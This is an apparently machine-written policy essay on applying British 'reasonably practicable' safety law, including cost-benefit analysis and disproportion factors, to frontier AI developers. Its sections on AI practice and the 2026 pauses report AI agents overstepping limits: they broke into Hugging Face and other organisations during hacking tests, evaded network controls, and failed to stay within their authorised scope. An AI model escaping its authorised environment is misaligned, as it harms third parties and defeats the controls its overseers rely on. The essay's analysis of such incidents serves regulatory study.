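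His historical evidence is weaker. He reviews thirteen well-known accidents, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and judges that prediction was useless or harmful in every one. But a list of disasters leaves out any accidents that calculation helped prevent, and some of his verdicts depend on guesses about what analysts did or would have done. His four examples of successful reasoning are all cases where an operator wanted to reject an expensive measure that others considered good practice. In one, the analysis showed that an offshore fire-fighting system could not stop a fire from spreading and would produce large amounts of superheated steam, which is a good reason to reconsider the system. Still, a dutyholder can use reasoned argument as easily as arithmetic to excuse itself, so a regulator would have to examine the argument just as closely.

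### How good practice ratchets upwards

Fingleton draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same reliance on qualitative judgement. He thinks operators give in to disproportionate demands partly because they lack figures to challenge them. He argues that in nuclear power, the latest plant shapes what inspectors regard as good practice, which inspectors and operators then treat as compulsory. Each new plant can therefore raise the demands on the next one even if nobody has found a greater risk.

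Fingleton's main example is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for the voluntary review that British regulators offer before anyone applies to build on a particular site. Its spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, as is normal for boiling-water reactors. Some inspectors objected, citing as relevant good practice the 30 cm limit on lifts at Sizewell B, a reactor of a fundamentally different design. They proposed alternatives including double lifting systems, major changes to the building, and ramps. One ramp would have needed a structure 230 metres long, which in effect meant redesigning the whole site. Fingleton considers these options grossly disproportionate and says some would have increased the risk. The regulator accepted the original design after a long and expensive dispute.

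Fingleton's example of a costly ventilation change with a negligible effect on dose comes from the same reactor. During the review, the design gained high-efficiency filters on the exhausts from the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. He uses the case to illustrate another cause of the ratchet, which is that operators often expect adding a control to take less effort than arguing with the regulator. Sometimes they don't ask the regulator what it would accept. One operator told him it had passed over modular manufacturing methods that could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would object, but the regulator told him that nobody had raised the matter.

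HSE's guidance lists as "fallacies" the beliefs that ALARP means raising standards continually and that a standard is ALARP because a few employers have adopted it. Under this guidance, inspectors should accept weaker controls if evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people thought. The inspectors who cited Sizewell B's lift limit also had to show that it was relevant to a different kind of reactor, and they evidently could not. The test gave the right answer, but slowly. ONR has since set up a policy team which, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK reforms nuclear regulation*, will run workshops to correct misunderstandings of relevant good practice.

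A rising standard can be justified even when the risk has stayed the same, because technology improves and controls become cheaper. A filter whose cost was grossly disproportionate for one generation of reactors may be a modest expense for the next. The ratchet does harm when regulators and operators carry a measure over from the last plant without comparing its cost with the risk reduction again.

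### What an AI developer could do

The table lists the main measures a frontier model developer can take, roughly in order of how much they interfere with the developer's plans.

| Measure | What the developer does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Tests the model for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders test it | Staff time, computing power and some secrecy |
| Safeguards against misuse | Trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters what goes in and out, and checks who some users are | Some legitimate uses that the safeguards block by mistake |
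| Security | Protects the model's weights from theft and confines models under test | Speed and convenience in research |
| Restricted release | Starts with few users, or withholds the weights or the riskiest functions | Revenue, and some outside research |
| Delay | Pauses training or postpones release until the safeguards are better | Time, and perhaps a lead over rivals |
| Not training | Abandons the model | Everything the model would have earned or achieved |

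*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer list of 27 measures and reports a survey of 76 experts about them. The experts considered four kinds of risk, from disruption of critical sectors to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Depending on the risk, between 70% and 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. Between 62% and 87% said the same of audits by outsiders before release. Between 51% and 78% supported thresholds, set by a third party, that would force a developer to halt. At least 91% thought each measure technically feasible.

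These answers help with listing the measures but hardly help with the decision. Uuk and colleagues surveyed experts on effectiveness and feasibility and did not weigh cost. They also assumed that the law would require the measures and that competent regulators would oversee them. Only six of the experts worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues deliberately looked for practices that some companies had adopted and others had not, so their list contains more candidates for good practice than established examples of it.

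HSE's preference for removing hazards would help to rank the candidate measures. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, or removing a harmful capability afterwards, comes closest to eliminating the hazard. Refusal training and output filters leave the capability in the model and are meant to contain it. Identity checks and rules of use are procedural, and HSE would want developers to depend on them least. This ranking holds only if the measures work, and a method meant to remove a capability may only hide it.

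### How far AI practice has converged

The nearest thing to an Approved Code of Practice for frontier AI is the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with developers and others. A developer that signs the Code can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In that chapter, developers of the most capable models promise to evaluate them, put safeguards in place, secure the weights and report serious incidents.

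There is considerable agreement about the kinds of measure a developer should take, but much less about how much of each is enough. Signatories to the Code judge whether a risk is acceptable by criteria they write themselves in their company safety frameworks. In the United States, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September 2026, but they will largely be policing themselves, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

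Release practices differ even more. OpenAI restricted access to the strongest hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Meta had published the weights of Muse Glimmer, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). Both decisions may be right if Astra is much more dangerous than Muse Glimmer, but developers have no common standard for deciding how openly to release a model.

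Even evaluation, which nearly everyone recommends, has no settled safe method. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Like the reactor ramps that would have added to the danger, these tests created risks of their own. A regulator that required "evaluations" without specifying how to confine the models could increase the danger.

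The main problem for frontier AI in 2026 is therefore too little established good practice. A regulator might ratchet up requirements by making every developer copy the latest safeguard of the most cautious one, but standards can also slip when nobody outside the industry maintains them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). HSE lets a dutyholder relax a standard it set for itself, provided it still meets the recognised one, but AI had no recognised standard on pausing.

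When a new technology lacks relevant good practice, HSE tells inspectors to apply what practice there is and then compare the risk with the sacrifice from first principles. AI developers could borrow some practice from older fields, such as computer security. But for measures specific to frontier models, a regulator would have to make this difficult comparison much sooner than it does in a factory.

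### The pauses of 2026

Delay used to be the easiest measure for a developer to dismiss as impracticable. But after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

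In September another OpenAI agent evaded network controls during training. OpenAI then announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

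These decisions show that a leading developer can stop work for weeks and stay in business. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra only days after restarting its largest run. The decisions do not show that a year's delay would be reasonable, or that even the short pauses were worth the sacrifice, since a company may choose to do more than the law would require. The summer pauses also came after the harm, whereas Asquith's test requires the dutyholder to weigh the risk beforehand. The shelved release is a better model of the duty, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and held the product back.

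One company's pause does not automatically set a standard for the others. According to HSE, a stricter practice becomes enforceable only after HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. The law of negligence, which governs claims for compensation, is similarly lenient. Brightmine's case summary, *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold (Bolts and Nuts) Ltd* (1968), gives the rule that an employer who follows a recognised practice is not at fault unless the practice is clearly bad. But employers must keep up with developing knowledge, and those who know more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions.

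The courts applied this distinction to hearing loss in the knitting industry of Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire. According to Old Square Chambers, the trial judge held that two better-informed employers knew of the risk by early 1983 and should have begun protecting workers by 1985. The Court of Appeal held them liable earlier, from late 1983, and employers with average knowledge only from January 1988, according to the judgment published by The National Archives (2011). The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three votes to two, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) records. Both rulings required employers who knew more to act sooner.

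For AI, this suggests that a company's disclosures about a risk may matter more to its rivals than its decision to pause. Once OpenAI had published what its agents did, other developers of similar agents could no longer easily claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. They would have to consider whether their own systems could do the same and include a pause in their list of measures, though a developer with better containment might reasonably carry on.

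A regulator could turn this experience into good practice by specifying when a developer must stop. For example, it could require a developer to suspend the affected training whenever an agent leaves its authorised environment, until the developer has found and fixed the cause. Such a rule would have a clear scope, as HSE's criteria require, and nobody would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to apply it. It would also put each developer at less of a disadvantage than pausing alone, because its rivals would face the same obligation. But it would not settle whether to postpone a model that has passed its tests and might still be dangerous. The regulator would have to decide that by comparing the risk removed with the losses caused by waiting.

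## Valuing the risk removed and counting the cost

When good practice does not settle whether a dutyholder must take a further measure, the decision depends on comparing the risk the measure would remove with the sacrifice it would require. British regulators use cost-benefit analysis to express both in money. HSE does not expect a detailed analysis every time. A simple comparison may be enough for many decisions, and detailed analysis is mainly useful for major hazards.

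The benefit of a measure is:

*fall in yearly accident probability × harm per accident × value of preventing that harm × years of operation*

The dutyholder may refuse the measure only if its cost, divided by this benefit, is greater than the disproportion factor. The terms mean the following:

- The fall in probability is the difference the measure makes. A valve that cuts the yearly chance of a leak from three in 10,000 to one in 10,000 gets credit for two in 10,000.
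- The harm per accident is the number of people it would kill, injure or make ill.
- The value of preventing that harm is a sum of money for each death, injury or illness.
- The years of operation are those in which the measure would be reducing the risk.
- The cost is the dutyholder's whole sacrifice over the same period.
- The disproportion factor is the allowance for "gross" disproportion, and its size is a dispute of its own.

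HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* limits how an operator can use a cost-benefit analysis. The analysis alone never shows that a risk is ALARP. It cannot excuse an operator from a specific statutory duty, or justify an intolerable risk or evidently poor engineering. It also cannot justify rejecting relevant good practice, unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. These limits leave established industries to use the analysis for measures beyond the usual ones. Frontier AI has little established practice, so the analysis could apply to most of the measures under consideration.

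### A chemical plant, worked through

In the checklist's example, a process at a chemical plant could explode, killing 20 people and injuring 340. Analysts put the chance at one in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The company wants to know how much it would be worth to eliminate the risk.

| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
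| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanently incapacitating injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

For the deaths, the company multiplies 20 by £1,336,800, then by 0.00001 for the yearly probability, then by 25. It calculates the other rows the same way. The calculation uses the full probability because the measure removes the whole risk. A measure that halved the risk would be worth half as much, about £4,640.

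The company is paying £9,283 to remove a chance of about one in 4,000 that the plant will explode at some point in its life. That may seem shockingly little when an explosion would kill 20 people, but if 4,000 such plants each spent this amount, they would together spend about £37 million and prevent one explosion on average. The table's values give the same total for the casualties of a single explosion.

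The result depends heavily on the probability, which is an estimate and not based on a count of explosions at this plant. If the true figure is one in 10,000, the benefit is ten times larger. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and it expects operators to show how the answer changes when they vary them. If a measure fails the test on an operator's best guess, but by a margin smaller than the uncertainty, HSE would not find that a compelling reason to leave the measure out. This rule is sensible when experts disagree by a factor of three, but the consultants in the study Miller cites disagreed by a factor of 10,000. With that much uncertainty, an operator following the rule could hardly ever reject a measure.

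The example also leaves out discounting, which reduces the weight of costs and benefits that arrive later. HSE follows the Treasury in discounting costs at 3.5% a year, but uses an effective rate of 1.5% for health and safety benefits because people value safety more as they grow richer. When HSE wrote its guide, forecasters expected income per head to grow by about 2% a year, which offsets 2 percentage points of the 3.5%. The chemical plant's benefit falls from £9,283 to about £7,700 at 1.5%, and would fall to about £6,100 at 3.5%. This gap widens with time, so the choice of rate matters much more for a waste store than for an AI model that its developer will replace within a year or two.

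### Where the value of preventing a fatality comes from

HSE took its values from its own study of the costs of workplace accidents and from research on road accidents for the transport ministry. Each value combines lost output, medical costs and a "human cost" that includes pain and grief. So the calculation for a chemical plant relies partly on a figure from road accident research, much as HSE's limits on individual risk did.

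Economists usually estimate the human cost from what people would pay for a little more safety. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of preventing a fatality is £2 million. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not what any of them would accept in exchange for certain death, and it becomes unreliable when the risk to each person is large.

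The £1,336,800 in the checklist dates from 2003. HSE raises the value each year in line with real income per head, so an operator who copied the printed figure today would understate the benefit. Fingleton's discussion of HS2, a high-speed railway, implies a more recent value of about £2 million. The builders spent £100 million on a tunnel to protect about 300 rare bats, or some £330,000 per bat, which he describes as a sixth of what the Treasury's appraisal manual, the Green Book, allows for a human life. Miller used a higher official value, £2.45 million, in his discussion of train protection.

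American agencies use much larger figures. The US Department of Transportation told its analysts to value a statistical life at $13.2 million in 2023, a little over £10 million at that year's exchange rate. If each death is valued at £10 million and the injury values stay the same, the benefit of preventing the explosion is about £52,600, compared with about £12,600 using the British £2 million. A gas detection system that would eliminate the risk for £30,000 would therefore cost more than twice its benefit on the British figure, but little more than half its benefit on the American one.

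Neither figure is necessarily wrong. Americans are richer on average, and their officials rely mainly on the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs, while British officials have relied on surveys. Even within one country, the value depends on policy choices. HSE doubles it for deaths from cancer, so preventing a death from radiation-induced leukaemia is valued at twice as much as preventing a death in a fire.

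Governments also disagree about how much preventing a death is worth. This weakens the main argument for using a relative test for AI, which is that an AI regulator would not have to choose among other regulators' limits. A regulator that avoids choosing a tolerable probability must instead choose a monetary value for preventing a death, and in close cases the measures it requires will depend on which government's figure it adopts.

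Defenders of the test can fairly reply that regulators disagree less about prices than about limits. The British and American values differ by a factor of about five, while the limits for accidents with many deaths set by HSE and ONR, both British regulators, differ by a factor of twenty. The choice of price also doesn't affect the decision on a measure that costs very little or an enormous amount. Finally, a British regulator can use the Treasury's figure, which other departments also use and ministers can answer for, instead of choosing one at random.

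The last reply works well for a chemical plant whose neighbours all live in Britain, but a frontier model could harm people anywhere. If the regulator used each country's own value, a safeguard that mainly protected people in poor countries would look less worthwhile than the same safeguard for people in rich ones. If it used the British value for everyone, it would be making a moral judgement that the Treasury never meant its figure to settle.

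### What counts as cost

Asquith's "money, time or trouble" covers more than the price of equipment. HSE lets the dutyholder count the cost of installation, operation, training and extra maintenance, as well as the business lost if the plant must shut down solely to put the measure in place. The dutyholder may also count continuing production losses, for example if a new guard slows down the line. HSE expects the dutyholder to justify any sum it assigns to less tangible burdens.

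Other rules stop dutyholders from inflating the total. They may count only the costs that are necessary and sufficient to achieve the reduction in risk, so an operator cannot base its estimate on a needlessly expensive safety system and then reject the measure as too expensive. The operator's ability to pay makes no difference, as ONR's policy on affordability also implies. The wealth of the people at risk does affect the comparison, though, because the value of preventing a fatality rises with national income.

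Lost production often decides whether a safety measure is reasonably practicable, and there are strict rules for counting it. If a factory must close for four days to do the work and loses £50,000 a day, it can count £200,000. But if that loss strongly influences the decision, HSE expects the factory to show that doing the work during planned maintenance would not change the result. The operator of an oil platform cannot count oil left unpumped during the work, because it is still in the ground. The operator can count the interest lost on the delayed income and some extra running costs. At 3.5% a year, selling £1 million of oil a year late costs £35,000.

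An AI developer that postponed a release would have to say which of these cases it resembled. It keeps the model, as the platform keeps its oil, and some customers will subscribe later. But the model can lose much of its value if a rival releases a better one during the delay, and the developer will never recover those sales. The cost of the delay would therefore lie between the interest on the delayed revenue and the whole of that revenue. The developer would also have to explain why it couldn't test the model alongside its other work before release.

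The dutyholder must subtract from a measure's cost any savings it brings, such as lower running costs or damage avoided. These savings can be worth more than the casualties prevented. Suppose the explosion in HSE's example would also destroy £50 million of equipment. Avoiding that damage is worth one four-thousandth of £50 million, or £12,500, compared with £9,283 for all the casualties. A measure costing £20,000 would have a net cost of £7,500, which is less than its safety benefit, so the company could not justify refusing it.

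HSE normally subtracts the avoided cost of rebuilding a plant from the cost of the safety measure. However, if the plant itself serves safety, for example by treating hazardous waste, the dutyholder may need to count that saving as a benefit instead. This favours safety because the disproportion factor multiplies only the benefits.

HSE does not require dutyholders to count the damage an accident would do to their reputation, share price or market share, although it notes that these often strongly influence decisions to invest in safer technology. A company might therefore have good commercial reasons to take a precaution that the legal calculation does not require. The AI companies that paused work in 2026 may have been in this position.

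### Why the benefits of the activity stay out

HSE counts only the costs that fall on the dutyholder, not those that fall on the public or anyone else. Yet it counts reductions in risk to workers, the public and the wider community as benefits. If a safeguard deprives other people of something useful, the dutyholder includes only the income it loses as a result. The calculation therefore favours safety even before anyone applies the disproportion factor.

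The calculation also leaves out the wider benefits that make people willing to tolerate a nuclear plant, as Fingleton notes in paragraph 199 of his review. According to paragraph 192, one reactor at Hinkley Point C, the station under construction in Somerset, should produce about 12 terawatt hours of electricity a year and could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year from burning gas. On these figures, a safety measure that delayed the reactor by a month would add 400,000 tonnes of emissions. Burning the gas would also harm people's health. The operator's calculation would include neither of these harms, and Fingleton says regulators cannot consider them in individual decisions.

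HSE held in 2001 that government could properly consider such matters but HSE could not. There are good reasons for this division. An inspector who knows about valves may know little about climate policy. Operators have an interest in exaggerating the good they do, and an inspector would find their claims hard to check. Ministers, who answer to voters, have often already considered the benefits when deciding to allow the industry.

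But a decision to allow nuclear power doesn't determine how much a month's delay to one reactor matters. If nobody considers that question, a regulator could insist on a measure that saves a small fraction of a life at the plant while the extra gas burned during the delay kills more people elsewhere. Fingleton wants government to take the wider benefits into account when it decides how much risk is tolerable and clarifies what is disproportionate. He also wants the legal test to include whether a measure might prevent "a desirable activity". Courts hearing negligence claims in England and Wales have been able to consider almost the same question since the Compensation Act 2006.

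The UK government has gone further and promised legislation that would let ONR weigh national security, climate and economic growth when carrying out its functions. The Nuclear Industry Association, which represents the companies that would benefit, called this essential for building at the necessary pace. The government also plans a commission to settle disputes between regulators. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* points out that the legislation would have to divide decisions between the commission and individual regulators. Presumably the commission would be a better place than a site inspection to weigh growth against safety.

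The government expects to complete all its nuclear reforms by the end of 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), but progress has been slow. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant headway on only ten of Fingleton's 47 recommendations.

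To count the wider benefits, a regulator must also judge what would happen without the activity. The figure of 4.8 million tonnes is based on gas replacing the reactor's output. If wind farms would replace it instead, the reactor avoids far less carbon. Stirling and Johnstone complain in their policy brief that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. Whether or not they are right about nuclear costs, a regulator that weighs a plant's benefits will have to make a similar comparison, and it has little experience of doing so.

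A legislature that copied the duty for AI would have to choose between the present rule and the planned one. Under the present rule, a developer could not defend a missing safeguard by pointing to the diseases its model might help to cure, and the regulator would not have to judge such disputed claims. But the duty would be strictest for developers who keep the smallest share of the benefits they create, such as those who release their models openly. A company that sells access to its model can count the income it loses when a safeguard turns customers away, while one that gives away the weights earns little directly from its users and so would have little to count, even if the safeguard deprived those users of just as much. This strictness would result from how the rule counts costs, not from a judgement that open release is especially dangerous, though people who think it is may welcome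 the result.

### Why nuclear operators mostly argue in words

Fingleton found that nuclear operators usually do only half of this calculation, despite the detailed rules for it. They widely use probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how likely each accident is and how much a measure would reduce the risk. But they seldom compare that reduction with a full account of the measure's cost, so most of their arguments stay qualitative. He blames this for some of the disproportionate decisions he describes, and wants operators to use cost-benefit analysis more widely and regulators to be ready to base decisions on it.

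ONR accepts part of this criticism, saying it knows of examples where industry or regulators interpreted the duty in ways that led to disproportionate outcomes. Stop Sizewell C's *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025), a submission from a group campaigning against a planned power station, argues that nuclear regulation is generally proportionate. These positions are compatible, since a regulator that is right in most cases can still be badly wrong in a few expensive ones.

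The reactor filters that Fingleton criticises show how a calculation could help. If the filters reduced the most exposed person's risk of fatal cancer by one in 200 million a year, and preventing a cancer death is worth £4 million (twice the usual £2 million), the benefit to that person is two pence a year. For 1,000 people with the same exposure over 60 years, the benefit is £1,200. No plausible disproportion factor could justify an expensive ventilation system on that basis. An inspector might reasonably object that the calculation covers only normal operation, and that filters in a fuel handling area also matter if someone drops a fuel assembly. The operator could then estimate the chance of such an accident and include it in the benefit, so that they would at least know which estimate any remaining disagreement was about.

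It is less clear that qualitative argument causes disproportionate decisions in general. Fingleton shows that most arguments are qualitative and that some decisions were excessive, but he does not compare cases argued in words with cases argued in figures. One of his own examples suggests that calculations limit spending only if the law lets the decision-maker act on them. EDF, the company building Hinkley Point C, has spent £700 million on designing and installing systems to protect fish. It had estimated that they would save 0.083 salmon and 0.028 sea trout a year, along with several hundred fish of other species. The spending went ahead because EDF was meeting conditions of its planning consent, to which the duty of reasonable practicability did not apply.

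An AI developer would have the opposite difficulty from a nuclear operator. It can work out fairly well what a safeguard costs in staff, computing power and lost sales. But it has nothing like a probabilistic safety assessment, so it would have to guess how much the safeguard would reduce the probability of harm.

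## Choosing the disproportion factor

After estimating a measure's cost and the harm it would prevent, a dutyholder still has to know how far the cost must exceed the benefit before it may refuse the measure. Asquith asked for a "gross" disproportion but gave no figure. Anyone who compares cost and benefit in money has to choose a number for "gross", and that choice can affect the result more than the value placed on a life.

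### Where 2, 3 and 10 came from

HSE has no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross. It tells its staff to judge each case and notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors to consider. Its general rule is that the higher the risk to individuals and the worse the possible accident, the more a dutyholder must be ready to spend for the same benefit.

The figures that regulators quote go back to the Sizewell B inquiry in the 1980s. According to ONR, John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about two when the risk is low and around ten when it is higher. Neither HSE's guide nor ONR's gives a derivation for these numbers. At a factor of ten, an operator must spend up to £10 for every £1 of safety benefit. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the operator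 may have to spend up to £20 million to prevent one.

HSE's Hazardous Installations Directorate, which deals with chemical plants and pipelines, uses rules of thumb that HSE describes as similar. But one of the directorate's specialist inspectors gave pipeline operators a higher ceiling. In *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis*, Rushton (2006) told them that the factor was "rarely" above about 30. His example was a hazard with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing two people, at a plant with 20 years to run. Eliminating it would save 0.004 lives on average, which is worth about £5,000. The operator should therefore be ready to spend up to £50,000 with a factor of ten, or £150,000 with a factor of 30.

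*The economic impact of ONR safety regulation* (Radov, Spackman and Koenig, 2016) describes a different approach on the railways. When HSE regulated rail safety, it argued against a very costly system for stopping trains that pass red signals, and never considered gross disproportion in making its case. An inquiry into the Southall and Ladbroke Grove crashes had recommended the system, but the railway adopted a much cheaper one that reduced the risk by slightly less. Radov, Spackman and Koenig worked for NERA, an economic consultancy that ONR had commissioned to review the economic effects of its regulation.

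| Sector | Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Up to 3 for workers; about 2 for low and 10 for high risks to the public | Locke's evidence, which ONR repeats in its guide |
| Chemical plants | "Similar rules of thumb" | HSE's guide to cost-benefit analysis |
| Pipelines | Rarely above about 30 | Rushton's presentation |
| Railways | None in HSE's analysis of train protection, though the later rail regulator defended the legal test | Radov and colleagues |
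| Other transport | None | Radov and colleagues |

ONR (2018) replied to the NERA review that it and HSE interpret gross disproportion consistently across all sectors. That claim is hard to reconcile with the table. ONR could answer that a slide from one inspector is not policy, and that the word "rarely" describes unusual cases. But an operator asking the most it might have to spend would have heard a figure three times higher from Rushton than from Locke.

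The difference between three and ten has mattered on the railways. The analysis of automatic train protection that Miller criticises put its cost at 3.1 times its benefit. The railway could narrowly justify refusing the system under a factor of three, but would have had to install it under a factor of ten. The deaths at Ladbroke Grove show how much a decision can rest on a number that nobody has derived, though they do not prove that three was too low, because the analysis already included some crashes without the system.

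Numerical disproportion factors seldom appear in nuclear regulation. In their interviews, Radov and colleagues found only one case where someone had applied a factor, which was ten, apparently because the hazard was large. They also found that few people in the field understood the numerical version of the test. ONR replied that operators had submitted several cost-benefit analyses in recent years, and that its inspectors sometimes roughly estimate what a risk reduction is worth before deciding whether to press for it.

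The word "gross" influences decisions even when nobody does a calculation. The NERA economists point out that an operator who hears that cost counts only when it is grossly disproportionate must feel very strongly about cost before mentioning it.

### The chemical plant with three factors

In HSE's chemical plant example, the company could eliminate a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. The benefit over 25 years was worth £9,283 at HSE's 2003 values. The table shows how the choice of factor changes the most the company would have to spend. It compares factors of 1, 3 and 10, first at those values and then with the higher values for preventing a death.

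| Value of preventing a death | Factor 1 | Factor 3 | Factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,336,800 (HSE, 2003) | £9,283 | £27,849 | £92,830 |
| £2 million (recent British value) | £12,600 | £37,800 | £126,000 |
| £10 million (roughly the American value) | £52,600 | £157,800 | £526,000 |

At the 2003 values, the company may refuse to buy the £30,000 gas detection system if the factor is one or three, but not if it is ten. At £2 million per death, it may refuse only if the factor is one. At the American value, it must buy the system whatever the factor.

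The largest figure in the table is 57 times the smallest, and the disproportion factor accounts for more of that range than the value placed on a life does. Two British inspectors who agree about everything else could reach figures that differ tenfold because they chose different disproportion factors.

Which column applies depends on whether the 20 people are workers or neighbours, which Locke's figures don't include. If they are workers, the factor is at most three, and at the 2003 values the company can leave the system out. If they are neighbours, the factor is between two and ten, and someone has to decide whether a one-in-100,000 chance of death is a low or high risk.

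### Reasons for spending more than the benefit

An economist would start with a factor of one, because spending £10 million to obtain £2 million of safety wastes £8 million. The waste is clearest with public money. Taxpayers are now paying to dismantle many British nuclear sites, and if the health service could prevent a death for £2 million, a site that spends £20 million to prevent one death uses money that could have prevented ten. Radov and colleagues write that other public services would not regard even a factor of two as good practice where the risks are well known and extremely low. The argument is weaker for private companies, because their savings would not go to hospitals, though their customers still pay for the precautions.

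Defenders of a higher factor have several replies. Each could in principle justify a specific number, but often not Locke's.

**Uncertainty.** Engineers build bridges stronger than they expect to need, and a factor above one can provide a similar margin. The margin should then depend on how uncertain the estimate is. Miller's point about averages applies here, because the highest possible value pulls the average above the best guess. If the guess is equally likely to be right, three times too high or three times too low, the average is 1.4 times the guess. With tenfold errors the average is 3.7 times the guess, and with hundredfold errors it is about 34 times.

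So uncertainty alone can justify a factor of two, ten or even more than 30. But in the last case, an operator that spends 34 times the benefit it calculated from its best guess is spending exactly the average benefit. Its spending is proportionate, and looks disproportionate only because it started with the wrong estimate. If it had started with the average, it would need no factor for uncertainty, and adding one would count the uncertainty twice. An operator also counts uncertainty twice if it makes cautious assumptions throughout its analysis and then multiplies the result by ten.

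This reason is the most relevant to frontier AI, where informed estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ by far more than tenfold. It would support a very large disproportion factor if the estimate were a developer's best guess, but none if it were a fair average of expert opinion. A regulator would therefore have to specify the kind of estimate before setting the factor.

Besides killing people, a serious nuclear accident could close reactors across the country and change energy policy for decades. The NERA economists note that the standard British model of accident costs excludes these wider effects, and that a disproportion factor could account for them. If the analysis counts £100 million of harm and misses another £200 million, the right factor is three. ONR already lets operators include clean-up costs and other social and economic harm outside the site, and the more of this harm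 they count, the smaller the factor should be.

HSE once considered formulas that would give each death more weight when an accident kills many people. According to Radov and colleagues, these formulas were widely criticised, and neither HSE nor ONR uses them now. British regulators therefore account for aversion to large accidents through separate limits on such accidents and through inspectors' judgement of what counts as gross disproportion.

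**Lack of choice.** People who live near a plant did not agree to its risks, and many would want an operator to spend more to protect them than to protect a willing volunteer. Surveys could measure how much more. HSE has done something similar for cancer by doubling the value of preventing a death, which is more transparent than adjusting the disproportion factor. But lack of choice can't fully explain Locke's figures, because his factor for low risks to the public is smaller than his ceiling for workers. Raising the factor for this reason also risks counting the same concern twice, since the upper limit for the public is already ten times stricter than the one for workers.

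The best reason for a disproportion factor that rises with the risk to each person is fairness to people at high risk. Suppose one plant exposes 10,000 people to a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000, and another exposes a million people to a risk of one in a million. Each causes one death a year on average. With a factor of ten for the first plant and one for the second, the first operator must spend up to £20 million a year to eliminate its risk, and the second only £2 million. A person who thinks it unfair to concentrate danger on a few would approve. This argument supports a rising factor, but it doesn't show that the higher factor should be ten.

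**Bias in the dutyholder's figures.** The company that would pay for a safeguard also estimates its cost and benefit. Rushton quoted a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who compared risk data to a captured spy who will say anything if tortured enough. A disproportion factor would correct for this bias if it were based on a comparison of past estimates with what later happened. A regulator could make that comparison for the cost of valves, but not yet for the chance that an AI model helps someone build a weapon.

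Another explanation is that the word "gross" is outdated. The transport safety expert Andrew Evans, whom the NERA economists quote, points out that Joseph Edwards's widow received £984 in compensation, or about £27,000 at 2009 prices. The official value of preventing a death in 2009 was £1.59 million, about 60 times as much. If the judges had the smaller sum in mind, even ten times that sum would be only £270,000, about a sixth of the 2009 value. On this view, an owner who spends in simple proportion to the risk today does far more than Asquith required.

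Evans is guessing at what the judges were thinking, and the Board gave them no calculation. Compensation also makes up for what a family has lost, which is different from what people would pay to avoid a risk. His argument is more convincing as a warning against combining an old multiplier with a new price. The rail regulator replied that Parliament would have used other words in 1974 if it had wanted another test, but the phrase Parliament used, "reasonably practicable", does not include the word "gross".

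None of these reasons yields all three factors of 2, 3 and 10. Uncertainty and omitted harm come closest to yielding a number, but an analyst can account for both more accurately by improving the estimate of the benefit.

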